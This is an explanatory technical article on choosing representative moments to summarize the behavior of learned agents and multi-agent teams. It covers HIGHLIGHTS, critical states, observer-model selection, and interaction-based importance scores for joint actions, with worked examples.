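# Summarizing the behavior of a team of learned agents by showing selected moments

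## What it means to summarize a team's policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called an *agent* learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical *reward* after each action, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in a shared environment, such as robots in a warehouse or a search party of drones and ground vehicles. Training produces a *policy*, the rule by which an agent or a whole team picks actions in each situation. Most modern policies are neural networks, and nobody can learn how the team will behave by reading through one. A *policy summary* is a small selection or condensed description of behavior, such as a handful of video clips, a compact graph, or one representative plan, meant to convey the whole policy to a person.

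Most of the research concerns a single agent. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers on making learned agents understandable. Seventeen of them present methods that imitate an opaque policy with a decision tree, and only one of those deals with several agents. Nine others condense a policy into a graph, and two of those cover teams. The survey's papers run only to 2024, but Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same imbalance. Methods for teams are therefore often adapted from single-agent ones, and much of the difficulty is choosing which moments to show when a moment's importance depends on what several agents do at once.

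### Policies, rewards and values

A *state* describes the environment at one time step, such as where the robot is, which doors are open, and how much battery remains. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end point or a step limit. A *trajectory* is any sequence of consecutive states and the actions taken in them. A policy π may be deterministic, choosing one action a = π(s) in each state s, or it may assign a probability to each action.

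The agent tries to maximize its *return*, the total reward still to come. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The *action value*, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

Many ways of choosing moments use action values, and a chess example from Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, helps to explain why. A chess program that earns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss receives no reward until the game ends, so searching its recordings for large rewards would find only endings. Action values link the result to the earlier moves that decided it. However, they are estimates, and Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) point out in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement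 Learning* that their quality depends on the length and settings of training.

With N agents, a *joint state* (x¹, …, xᴺ) combines the states of all the agents, and a *joint action* (a¹, …, aᴺ) combines the actions they take at one step. A *joint policy* maps each joint state to probabilities over joint actions. The next state and the reward depend on the whole joint action, and the agents usually choose at the same moment, without first seeing what the others do.

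In a fully cooperative team, every agent receives the same reward. This keeps their incentives aligned, but the reward doesn't show which agent earned it. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents gathering resources on a grid. Agent A observes a resource and moves away from it, while agent B picks one up elsewhere in the same step. Because the team's reward is positive, A may learn to keep moving away. A person who scored the recording by reward could also mistake A's move for a good one.

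### Who has what information

Many systems separate training from execution, and the agents may have different information in each phase. Under centralized training and execution, a central process pools information from all the agents in both phases. In the strictest version, that process controls the entire team, which makes the problem a single-agent one with a very large set of actions. Under decentralized training and execution, each agent learns and acts on its own observations alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment. A common compromise is to centralize only the training. While the agents learn, a "critic", a network that estimates values, uses information from the whole team. Afterwards, each agent's policy needs only its own observations.

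The execution phase matters more for summarization. A team under central control has one joint policy, recorded as sequences of joint states, while a team of N agents with decentralized execution has N policies and N partial records. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) argue in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* that decentralized execution makes it difficult to infer from the raw trajectories which agents were cooperating or in what order the team completed its tasks, since each policy governs only its own agent's behavior.

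### The selection problem

The obvious way to convey a policy is to play the recordings. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, objected that much of a recording is dull (their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour) and that viewers may give up or stop paying attention before an important state comes along. They stated summarization as a selection problem instead. Given recorded runs of an agent, choose a set of trajectories

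T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩,

where each trajectory consists of l consecutive states and the actions taken in them, ⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩. The number k is the *summary budget*. The viewer watches k × l steps in all, however long the original recordings were. Amir and Amir chose clips over single frames because an isolated action means little without what surrounds it; one second of a self-driving car reveals almost nothing about how it drives.

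The same formula applies to a team if each s is a joint state and each a is a joint action. The goal is to choose the set T that best conveys the policy, but the notation does not define "best". A definition needs a score for how much a moment matters, probably a rule against showing near-duplicates, and perhaps a weight for how often a situation comes up. HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm in the same paper, defines "best" using the agent's action values.

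*Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) also allows for a formulation with no fixed budget, where the goal is to find the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as coverage of the state space. The summary needed to meet such a guarantee grows quickly as the team gets larger.

If each agent has five actions, such as moving in one of four directions or waiting, then two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 5⁴ = 625, and ten have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. A recording of 10,000 steps would contain at most about 0.1% of the ten-agent team's joint actions, even if the team never repeated one. The number of joint states grows in the same way.

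A summary only has to cover the behavior that occurs, and Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) observe in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a trained policy may reach only a small set of states in practice. The large number of possible joint actions becomes a problem when a method needs to compare the joint action the team took with the alternatives, because nearly all of those are missing from the recording.

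Giving each agent its own policy avoids the large table of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have only 50 action values in total at any step. But those values do not measure how good any particular combination of actions is. For example, whether a robot should move toward a crate that is too heavy for one robot depends on whether its partner is moving toward it too. A value the robot learned alone averages over whatever its partner did during training, so it does not distinguish between the two cases.

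### A rescue team of three

In a small example from Boggess and colleagues, one aerial robot and two ground robots operate on a grid that contains a victim, an obstacle and a fire. The aerial robot and one ground robot must work together to rescue the victim, and both ground robots are needed to remove the obstacle. Any robot can fight the fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it. A robot can detect a task only from a neighboring cell. Robots that complete a task together do so at the same step and share the reward.

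Even this team can complete its mission in many ways. Either ground robot can help with the victim and any of the three robots can handle the fire, so there are six ways to divide the work. The team must clear the obstacle before dealing with the fire, but the rescue can come first, last or in between. If tasks finish one at a time, that gives 18 plans, not counting different routes across the grid. Boggess and colleagues extract the trained team's most likely plan as its summary.

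A summary of one robot can lose much of this. A clip of the aerial robot hovering beside the victim for several steps looks like a malfunction, unless it also shows that a ground robot is still making its way around the wall to join it. So a team summary has to show who works with whom, which a single-agent summary doesn't need to do. It also has to show the order in which the team completes its tasks, and one robot's recording often leaves out part of that order. A ground robot's recording shows the whole order if that robot helps with the rescue, clears the obstacle and then fights the fire, but in 12 of the 18 plans no robot takes part in all three tasks. If the aerial robot fights the fire, for instance, its recording contains the rescue and the fire but not its teammates' work on the obstacle.

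A *convention* is a choice among several workable ways of coordinating, where the whole team has to choose the same one. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. More generally, according to Maisonhaute and colleagues, a known difficulty for agents that learn independently is that a task may have two or more good equilibria (combinations of policies from which no agent gains by departing alone) that are incompatible with each other. Total reward will not identify the robots' convention, since keeping left and keeping right earn the same.

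Conventions are also hard to show in a summary with a limited number of clips. A viewer who sees the robots pass on the left once cannot tell whether they always do. Establishing the habit takes several similar clips, which a rule against near-duplicates removes.

### What the viewer wants the summary for

Amir and colleagues hypothesize in a position paper that the best choice of moments within the budget depends on what the viewer will do with the summary. They did not test this experimentally, but the uses they and others describe place such different demands on a summary that it is hard to see how one selection could serve them all.

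Someone who wants to predict what the team will do needs to see its ordinary behavior, with some indication of how often each situation arises. For example, the human operator in the rescue scenario that Boggess and colleagues sketched in 2025 uses knowledge of what the robots tend to do to prioritize urgent tasks or allocate resources. One idea from Amir and colleagues is to pick the examples from which a learning algorithm could best reconstruct the policy, on the theory that these would also help people generalize. But nobody knows how a given viewer generalizes. One person may work out what the robots are trying to achieve and reason from there, while another just learns what they do in certain kinds of situations. In the same researchers' earlier work, examples selected for one of these models of generalization often gave poor reconstructions under the other.

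To help someone choose between two teams, a summary needs clips that show where the teams behave differently. Clips in which they behave alike don't help with that choice, however important the moment. For example, two rescue teams might differ only in whether they prioritize the victim or the fire, and a single well-chosen pair of clips could be enough to choose between them.

A person who will join the team, perhaps by steering one of the ground robots remotely, has to fit in with the team's existing habits, so roles and conventions are worth showing even when nothing dramatic happens. For example, seeing the corridor rule may help this person more than seeing the rescue.

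A summary meant to reveal failures needs to show rare and bad moments, and teams can fail in a way that single agents cannot. Gross and colleagues define a *coordination failure* as one caused by incompatible choices among agents that each act greedily on their own value estimates, rather than by any one agent's inability to act well. For example, one ground robot might wait at the obstacle for its partner while the partner waits beside the victim for the aerial robot, which has gone looking for the fire. Each robot's choice is sensible on its own, so the problem is visible only when all three are shown together. Such failures are also hard to detect automatically. Gross and colleagues check whether an episode's total reward falls below a threshold, but they acknowledge that this test cannot distinguish incompatible choices from one agent playing badly.

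A summary made to expose failures will mislead a viewer who takes it as a forecast, since five clips of collisions make it look as if the team always collides. Amir and Amir worried that viewers would give specific events too much or too little weight, and wanted summaries to include the likelihood of the situations shown. A summary can also make a team look better than it is. Amir and Amir compared their approach to sports scouting videos, but noted that these often include only successes. An operator deciding how much autonomy to grant a team needs to see both its usual behavior and its failures, and to know how often each occurs.

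## HIGHLIGHTS: selecting important moments for a single agent

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm scores a moment by how much the agent could lose by choosing badly. Amir and Amir illustrate the idea with driving. Which turn a car takes in a city hardly matters if the next one gets it to its destination at about the same time, but missing a highway exit can cause a long delay. A summary with room for only a few clips should show moments like the exit. Many later methods build on HIGHLIGHTS or use it as a baseline.

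### The importance score

The importance of a state s is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values there:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose Pac-Man can move in four directions, and the expected future score ranges from 885 to 915 points depending on the direction. The importance of that state is 30. If a ghost appears directly to the left, moving left ends the game, so the value of that action drops to 0 and the importance rises to 915.

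Saulières traces this notion of importance to work by Clouse in 1996. Before HIGHLIGHTS, researchers had used the formula to decide when a teacher who can give only limited advice should help a learning agent.

The formula ignores which action the agent took, and if an agent always takes its highest-valued action, its mistakes can't be found from its own estimates. Viewers can see its mistakes only in what happens next, for example when the ghost catches Pac-Man anyway. This is one reason to show clips that continue past the important state.

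### How the algorithm builds a summary

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in a simulator and builds the summary as it goes:

1. At each step, it adds the current state and action to a buffer that holds only the latest l steps.
2. It computes the importance of the current state from the agent's action values.
3. If the summary has fewer than k clips, the state gets a place. If the summary is full, the state has to beat the least important clip, which it then replaces.
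4. The simulation continues for a few more steps before the algorithm saves the buffer as a clip, so the clip shows both what led up to the important state and what followed.
5. After admitting a state, the algorithm ignores the states that come soon after it, so that clips don't overlap.

Amir and Amir showed viewers k = 5 clips of l = 40 steps each, for a total of 200 steps. The clips came from 50 simulated games, with a gap of 50 states between clips. Each clip included the important state, the 29 steps before it, and the 10 steps after it.

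Because the algorithm never stores the full recordings, it needs little memory, and it can run while the agent is still learning. However, the gap favors earlier states over later ones. A state with an importance of 5 might be added to the summary and block a state with an importance of 9 that occurs 20 steps later, after the clip has ended. While the summary still has room, even the opening state of the first game is added and blocks the states right after it. Running 50 games reduces this problem, since similar situations come up again. Amir and Amir note that the algorithm would also work offline, where it could score every state before choosing any.

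### HIGHLIGHTS-DIV

If the most important states in a game all look alike, the basic algorithm fills the summary with near-copies of one scene. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant from the same paper, instead finds the clip whose important state is most similar to the new state and replaces that clip only if the new state is more important. This requires a measure of similarity, such as the distance between two lists of numbers that describe the states.

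For example, suppose the budget is two clips with no gap, and states arrive with scores of 4, 9, 8 and 3. The 8 resembles the 9, and the 3 resembles the 4. Both methods first accept the 4 and the 9. The basic method then replaces the 4 with the 8 and rejects the 3, so it ends with the 9 and the 8, two versions of the same scene. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV rejects the 8 after comparing it with the 9, then rejects the 3 after comparing it with the 4, so it ends with the 4 and the 9.

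The variant doesn't guarantee variety, however. If the same states arrived in the order 9, 8, 4, 3 and the first two filled the summary, neither of the others could replace them, and the viewer would see the same scene twice. The rule also has no threshold for how similar two states must be, so a new state is compared with the clip it resembles most, even if the resemblance is slight. If a new kind of situation scores 8 and the most similar clip scores 9, the algorithm rejects the new state, even though it keeps a clip that scores 4.

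### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested both methods with agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants recruited online watched summaries of two agents side by side and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf. They received a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. The videos did not show the score.

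The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with two baselines. One baseline showed the first clips the agent encountered, similar to watching the agent until time ran out, and the other showed random clips. The second experiment had 48 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips. Every participant saw summaries from all the methods in their experiment.

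The results are odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio divides the odds under one method by the odds under another. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they chose correctly about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio |
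|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS vs. first clips | 40 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS vs. random clips | 40 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS vs. random clips | 48 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV vs. random clips | 48 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV vs. HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 48 | 4.2 |

The largest number reflects the weakness of the first-clips baseline more than the strength of HIGHLIGHTS. The first clips were especially misleading for the 200-game and 2,000-game agents, the pair that should have been easiest to tell apart. Participants often described the better agent's play as risky, probably because it took more chances early in the game. Random clips are a tougher baseline. HIGHLIGHTS beat them significantly for only one pair in the first experiment, the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, but for all three pairs in the second.

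HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on the basic method only for the two weakest agents, which are the hardest to tell apart. Participants often explained their choice between these two by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the 200-game agent. Since everyone apparently saw the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, much of the improvement may come from that clip.

In the first experiment, participants compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. The second experiment also found higher accuracy with HIGHLIGHTS and no difference in confidence. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary assume it was enough because they don't know what it left out. If so, asking viewers whether they feel they understand an agent is a poor way to test a summary.

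### Weaknesses of the score and attempts to fix them

Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score is sensitive to the number of actions. An action the agent would never take can determine the score. For example, if a car can swerve into a barrier at any moment, every state on that road looks important. Extra actions also widen the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values by chance. Suppose all the actions in a state are equally good, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The expected gap is then about 2.3 with five actions and 3.9 with 25, the number of joint actions for two agents with five actions each.

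Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, replaced the worst action in the formula with the second best, which changes how states are ranked. Suppose one state has four actions with values 10, 9, 9 and −10, and another has values 10, 2, 2 and 2. Best minus worst gives 20 and 8, so the state with one disastrous action ranks first. Best minus second best gives 1 and 8, so the state with only one good action ranks first. The newer formula can still miss important states. If Pac-Man has ghosts on two sides and two equally good escape routes, the score is zero.

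Both formulas compare actions from a list, so neither applies directly to a robot that can choose any steering angle. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) points out that earlier summary methods relied on a discrete set of actions, and proposes a measure based on divergence, which is how far apart two probability distributions are.

Another weakness is that the importance score comes from the agent's own action values. A poorly trained agent's values may not reflect the danger in a situation that any person would consider critical, so the summary omits the moments that would expose this flaw. This may have happened in the experiments, where participants rated HIGHLIGHTS summaries as significantly more helpful than random clips only for the 2,000-game agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the weaker agents' values may have been too inaccurate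 to pick good moments, although another possible explanation is that those agents had fewer skills to show. They propose combining the importance scores of several agents as a remedy.

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) multiplied the best-minus-worst gap by an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal, then averaged the result over a whole trajectory. They used both the original gap and the new formula to rank good and bad runs collected throughout training. In a simulated moon landing, the top five runs under the original gap averaged a reward of 117 and lasted the full 1,000 steps, which suggests that the lander was wandering. Under the new formula, the top five averaged a reward of 207 and took 319 steps. In Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up a jointed arm, the difference was tiny (70.0 steps against 68.8).

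These results show that the new formula finds good runs, but those runs are not necessarily informative. A score that rises as the agent approaches its goal will tend to leave failures out of a summary. Clifford and colleagues also found that their ranking is less useful for a fully trained agent, because nearly all of its runs are equally good.

A HIGHLIGHTS summary also doesn't show how often a moment occurs. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) counted how often the agent visited each state and took each action, and used these counts to select both common and rare situations. They also selected moments by how certain the agent's choices were and how sharply the expected reward changed, along with sequences that showed the agent overcoming a challenge on the way to its goal. Viewers who saw only good moments or only bad ones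 could form the wrong expectations of an agent. Clips of frequent and infrequent states gave viewers a more accurate sense of the agent's general ability.

HIGHLIGHTS summaries can make it hard to compare two agents. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) observed that two competent agents often rate the same states as important and act alike in them, so their separate summaries look similar even if the agents differ elsewhere. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, lets one agent play while checking at each step which action the other would choose. When the actions differ, the simulation follows the second agent for a few steps, then returns to the branching point. The algorithm selects the disagreements that lead to states of very different value, according to both agents' estimates combined.

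Amitai and Amir had 74 people judge which of two agents was better at Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. People who saw moments where the agents disagreed did significantly better than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries on all three pairs of agents. The HIGHLIGHTS group often thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which its frog hopped back and forth between logs. In a second study, 45 people answered questions about the driving habits of simulated cars, and showing disagreements had a significant advantage in only one comparison. That advantage came mostly from the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car, which happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Such accidents are hard to avoid with only five clips. Confidence did not differ between the methods in either study, even when accuracy did.

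Other researchers have tried to explain the agent's choices in the clips. Huber and colleagues combined the clips with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the agent's choice. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that these maps fell short in a user study, and instead splits the expected reward into parts so that a viewer can see which goal an action serves.

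### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, developed a similar idea in the same year. A *critical state* is one in which the policy strongly prefers a few actions over all the others. One way to detect this is through the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the available actions:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

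The entropy H(s) is zero if the policy always picks the same action in state s and highest if all actions are equally likely. A state is critical if H(s) falls below a chosen threshold.

This works only if the policy acts randomly when its choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training may produce a policy that picks one action everywhere, even on an empty road, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies to earn reward while also acting as randomly as possible. Even so, they found entropy less reliable than action values, because a policy can exploit quirks of the environment to appear random. Their alternative measures how much better the best action is than the average one:

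maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a)

Here |A| is the number of actions. This version gives the two example states above nearly equal scores, 5.5 and 6. One terrible action among many barely changes the average, so this version is less sensitive to actions the agent would never take.

To avoid repetition, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps and took the most critical 10%. They grouped these into ten clusters by similarity in the policy network's internal representation and showed the most critical state from each. Because they grouped the states after recording, the order in which states arrived didn't affect the result, unlike in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

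A test of the approach used two highway-driving policies with similar crash rates, one crash per 700 steps and one per 640. The worse policy had less training and failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one handled. Sixty people saw either critical states, a minute of continuous driving or random states, then said in which situations they would take over the controls. Only those who saw critical states chose to take over significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. They also reported less trust in the worse policy, but that difference was not significant.

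In an earlier test with 72 people, researchers built sets of critical states for the game Pong by hand and planted errors in some of them. Trust fell sharply when the paddle made a wrong move. It did not fall significantly when the set lacked a situation that should have been critical, although there was weak evidence that these viewers took over more often. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that viewers must know the task well enough to notice an absence. HIGHLIGHTS has the same problem when a weak agent's values do not mark the moments it handles badly as important.

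### Selecting examples that let an observer rebuild the policy

Importance and criticality both describe the moment itself. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, instead asked what a viewer could infer from the examples. They chose k state–action pairs, T, to maximize

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

where π* is the agent's true policy, M is a model of how the observer generalizes, π̂(T, M) is the policy that model reconstructs from the examples, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. A dull but typical moment can earn a place if it helps the observer predict many others.

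Lage and colleagues tried two models of the observer. In *imitation learning*, the observer predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar states. The selection method repeatedly adds the example that most reduces this model's errors on the remaining states. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer works out which rewards would explain the agent's behavior, then predicts what an agent seeking those rewards would do. Each example rules out some possible rewards, and the method searches for a small set of examples that rules out as many as the full policy does.

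Examples selected for one of these models often work poorly for the other. In simulations with the grid-navigation summaries that the researchers later showed to people, the models predicted 78% and 100% of the agent's actions in the test states when the summaries were selected for them, and 11% and 22% when the summaries were selected for the other model.

The results with people were less clear. Lage and colleagues asked 147 participants to study a summary and predict the agent's actions in new states. In a task about choosing HIV treatments, with the disease and drug names disguised, 78% described reasoning by similarity. Participants predicted 45% of actions correctly if they saw examples selected for imitation and 33% if they saw examples selected for inverse reinforcement learning, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

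In the grid task, accuracy was about the same with both types of summary (38% and 37%, where guessing would give 20%), but it varied with how people reasoned. Those who described working out the agent's goal got 66% right, while those who described matching similar states got 27%, though these groups had only 20 and 11 people. Most of the other explanations were too vague to classify, which makes it hard to tailor a summary to its viewer. The study compared the two observer models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either would select better examples than HIGHLIGHTS.

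## Scoring a joint state from the team's action values

The single-agent importance score carries over to a team with no change in notation. If a is a joint action and Q(s, a) is the team's expected return after taking it, the *joint range* of a joint state s is

R(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A large joint range means the team has a lot to lose in that state. It doesn't show whether the outcome depends on one agent or several, or whether their actions have to match.

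### Three states with the same joint range

Three made-up states, constructed for illustration, show the problem. Two robots each choose between two actions, labeled 1 and 0.

- **State A** is a joint lift. The value is 10 if both robots lift a heavy crate, 0 if only one lifts, and 4 if neither does, since both are then free to do something else.
- **State B** has separate pickups. Each robot stands beside its own parcel, and each pickup adds 5.
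- **State C** depends only on agent 1, whose choice is worth 10 or 0. Nothing agent 2 does makes a difference.

| State | Q(1,1) | Q(1,0) | Q(0,1) | Q(0,0) | Joint range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: joint lift | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| B: separate pickups | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| C: agent 1 only | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The joint range is 10 in all three states, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another, but each state needs a different clip. A viewer can understand state C by watching agent 1 alone, and state B by watching each agent in turn. In state A, neither agent's action makes sense without the other's.

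### Combining the agents' separate ranges

Another option is to compute a range for each agent from its own action values, then combine the ranges. Suppose each robot takes the better action (lift, pick up, or agent 1's 10-point choice) 90% of the time, and its action values average over its partner's actions. In state A, lifting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 to agent 1, and not lifting is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Both agents therefore have a range of 8.6.

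| State | Agent 1's range | Agent 2's range | Sum | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: joint lift | 8.6 | 8.6 | 17.2 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| B: separate pickups | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| C: agent 1 only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The maximum ranks C first. It suits a viewer looking for moments when a single agent could ruin everything, but it ranks the joint lift second.

The sum and the minimum both rank A first, but each has a flaw that gets worse as the team grows. The sum counts the same crate twice, giving 17.2 when the team can lose at most 10. It also favors crowded scenes, so ten robots with 2 points each at stake would score 20 and outrank the lift. The minimum drops to zero if even one agent has nothing to do, so adding a third robot that is charging its battery would remove the lift from the summary.

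State A also comes first only because the robots are reliable. If an agent's partner lifts with probability p, the agent's range in state A is

|10p − 4(1 − p)| = |14p − 4|

At p = 0.5 the range is only 3, so A ranks below B under both the sum and the minimum. At p = 2/7 the range is zero, so each robot's values for lifting and not lifting are equal, even though the team's result still depends on whether the robots match. State A outranks B only if p is above 9/14, or about 64%. This matters in practice because agents often take random actions during training to explore, and values learned alongside a partner that sometimes acts randomly may not suit the finished team.

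### The interaction term

The 14 in that formula is the *interaction term*, which compares the joint actions that match with those that don't:

Δ(s) = Q(1,1) + Q(0,0) − Q(1,0) − Q(0,1)

It equals 10 + 4 − 0 − 0 = 14 in state A, 10 + 0 − 5 − 5 = 0 in state B, and 10 + 0 − 10 − 0 = 0 in state C. It is nonzero only in state A, the one state where the actions must match.

Rearranging the terms shows why:

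Δ(s) = [Q(1,1) − Q(0,1)] − [Q(1,0) − Q(0,0)]

The first bracket is what agent 1 gains by choosing action 1 when its partner also chooses it, and the second is what it gains when its partner doesn't. In state A, these gains are 10 and −4. Agent 1 gains 5 in state B and 10 in state C whatever its partner does, so the brackets cancel in both states.

The term's sign depends on how the actions are labeled. Swapping the names of agent 1's actions turns 14 into −14, so a ranking should use the absolute value unless the labels have a fixed meaning. If 1 always means "act" and 0 always means "wait", a negative value indicates that the agents' actions are redundant. For example, if either robot alone can put out a fire worth 10 points, the term is 10 + 0 − 10 − 10 = −10.

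The interaction term is also large where a team relies on a convention. Suppose two robots meeting in a corridor earn 10 for keeping to the same side and 0 for colliding. The joint range is 10, as in the other examples, and the gap between the best and second-best joint actions is zero, but the interaction term is 20.

However, the interaction term doesn't measure how much depends on one agent. If agent 1's choice in state C were worth 1,000 points, the term would still be zero, and a summary based only on it would leave out the mistake that would lose the most points. It makes more sense to use the joint range to decide whether a moment matters and the interaction term to decide whether the clip has to show several agents.

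When each agent has more than two actions, we have to choose which actions to compare. One option is to compare the actions the agents took with each pair of alternatives, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons for two agents with five actions each, and keep the largest result. Another is to build on the variance of the action values. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, scored a single agent's states by this variance, counting every action as equally likely. In a maze with a wall of cliffs and one gap, the gap scored highest.

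Over the four joint actions, the variance is 16.75 in state A, 12.5 in B and 25 in C, so ranking the states by variance alone puts C first. But for any number of actions, the variance can be split into a part for each agent's average effect and a remainder for their interaction. In state A, each agent's average effect accounts for 2.25 and the interaction for 12.25, or 73% of the total. In B and C, the interaction accounts for none of the variance.

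### More than two agents

The simplest extension is to calculate the term for every pair of agents while the rest of the team keeps the actions it took. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each agent has five actions, the calculation needs values for 761 joint actions: the one the team took, the 40 in which one agent acts differently, and the 720 in which two agents do. The full table has 9,765,625 values. A network can produce 761 values quickly, but estimating them in a simulator with 100 runs per joint action takes 76,100 runs for a single state.

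A pair's interaction term depends on what the other agents are doing. Suppose a crate needs three robots, and the value is 10 if all three lift and 0 otherwise. When all three lift, every pair has an interaction term of 10. When none of them lifts, every pair's term is 0, because changing one or two actions leaves the value at 0. The score therefore does not reflect the 10 points the team would gain if all three lifted.

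The *Shapley interaction index*, a measure from game theory, deals with this by averaging over what the others might do. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives it for agents i and j in a group of n as

φᵢⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

Here S runs over every subset of the other agents, and v(S) is the value the group achieves when only the agents in S take part. To score a joint state, v(S) could be the team's action value when the agents in S lift and the others wait. With two agents, the index reduces to the interaction term. In the three-robot crate example, a pair scores 10 when the third robot lifts and 0 when it waits. The index averages these two scores, so it gives 5 whatever the team did.

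Scoring a state this way requires 2ⁿ values for n agents, even with only two actions per agent. That is 1,024 values for ten agents and more than 134 million for 27. *Det-MASO* (2026) computed the index exactly for a trained group of agents that generate investment signals, by evaluating every subset. It needed only one calculation for the group, rather than one for every moment, because it described how the agents relate to each other overall. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) considers the related Shapley value, which measures one agent's contribution, and judges that calculating it exactly takes too much computation for teams of hundreds. Randomness in the environment adds to the computation, since each estimate then needs several episodes.

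Even an average over pairs doesn't identify which larger groups have to act together. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which exactly two of five drones must climb to relay messages. If all five climb, three have to change their action before anything improves, so no comparison limited to two changes will reveal the problem. A term for a group of k agents needs 2ᵏ values, and the number of possible groups also grows, from 120 groups of three to 252 groups of five in a team of ten.

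Gupta and colleagues calculate that if each drone independently decides whether to climb, with the same probability, the team succeeds at most 34.56% of the time. If drones 1 and 2 always climb and the others never do, the team succeeds every time without any communication. A viewer would need to learn this division of roles.

### Team values built from the agents' own values

The calculations so far assume that the value of any joint action is available. A table of these values would be large, so many training methods instead give each agent its own value function and combine the outputs. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add them. QMIX, the method in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), passes them through a "mixing network" whose weights can change with the state but are never negative. Within a state, the team's value therefore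 never falls when one agent's value rises.

This makes the joint range easy to compute. The best joint action is the one in which every agent takes its own highest-valued action, and by the same reasoning the worst is the one in which every agent takes its lowest. If f is the mixing function, then

R(s) = f(max Q₁, …, max Q_N) − f(min Q₁, …, min Q_N)

For ten agents with five actions each, this takes 50 individual values and two passes through the mixing network. With VDN, f is a sum, so the joint range is the sum of the agents' separate ranges. The trained team can run without the mixing network, so anyone who wants to summarize the team later has to keep a copy of that network.

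In QMIX, the agents' separate ranges are not safe to compare, because an agent's own value does not by itself estimate an expected return and the mixing network can undo any change of scale. If one agent's values were all 100 times larger, the network could divide them by 100 and the team would behave identically, but that agent would dominate a sum or maximum of the ranges. Varying one agent's value inside f while holding the others fixed is a better way to measure how much its choice matters, because the result is on the scale of the team's reward.

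More seriously, no such model can represent state A. Lifting is better for agent 1 when agent 2 lifts (10 against 0) and worse when agent 2 doesn't (0 against 4), so agent 1's own value for lifting would have to be both higher and lower than its value for not lifting. *MAVEN* (2019) calls team values *nonmonotonic* when the ranking of one agent's actions depends on what the others do.

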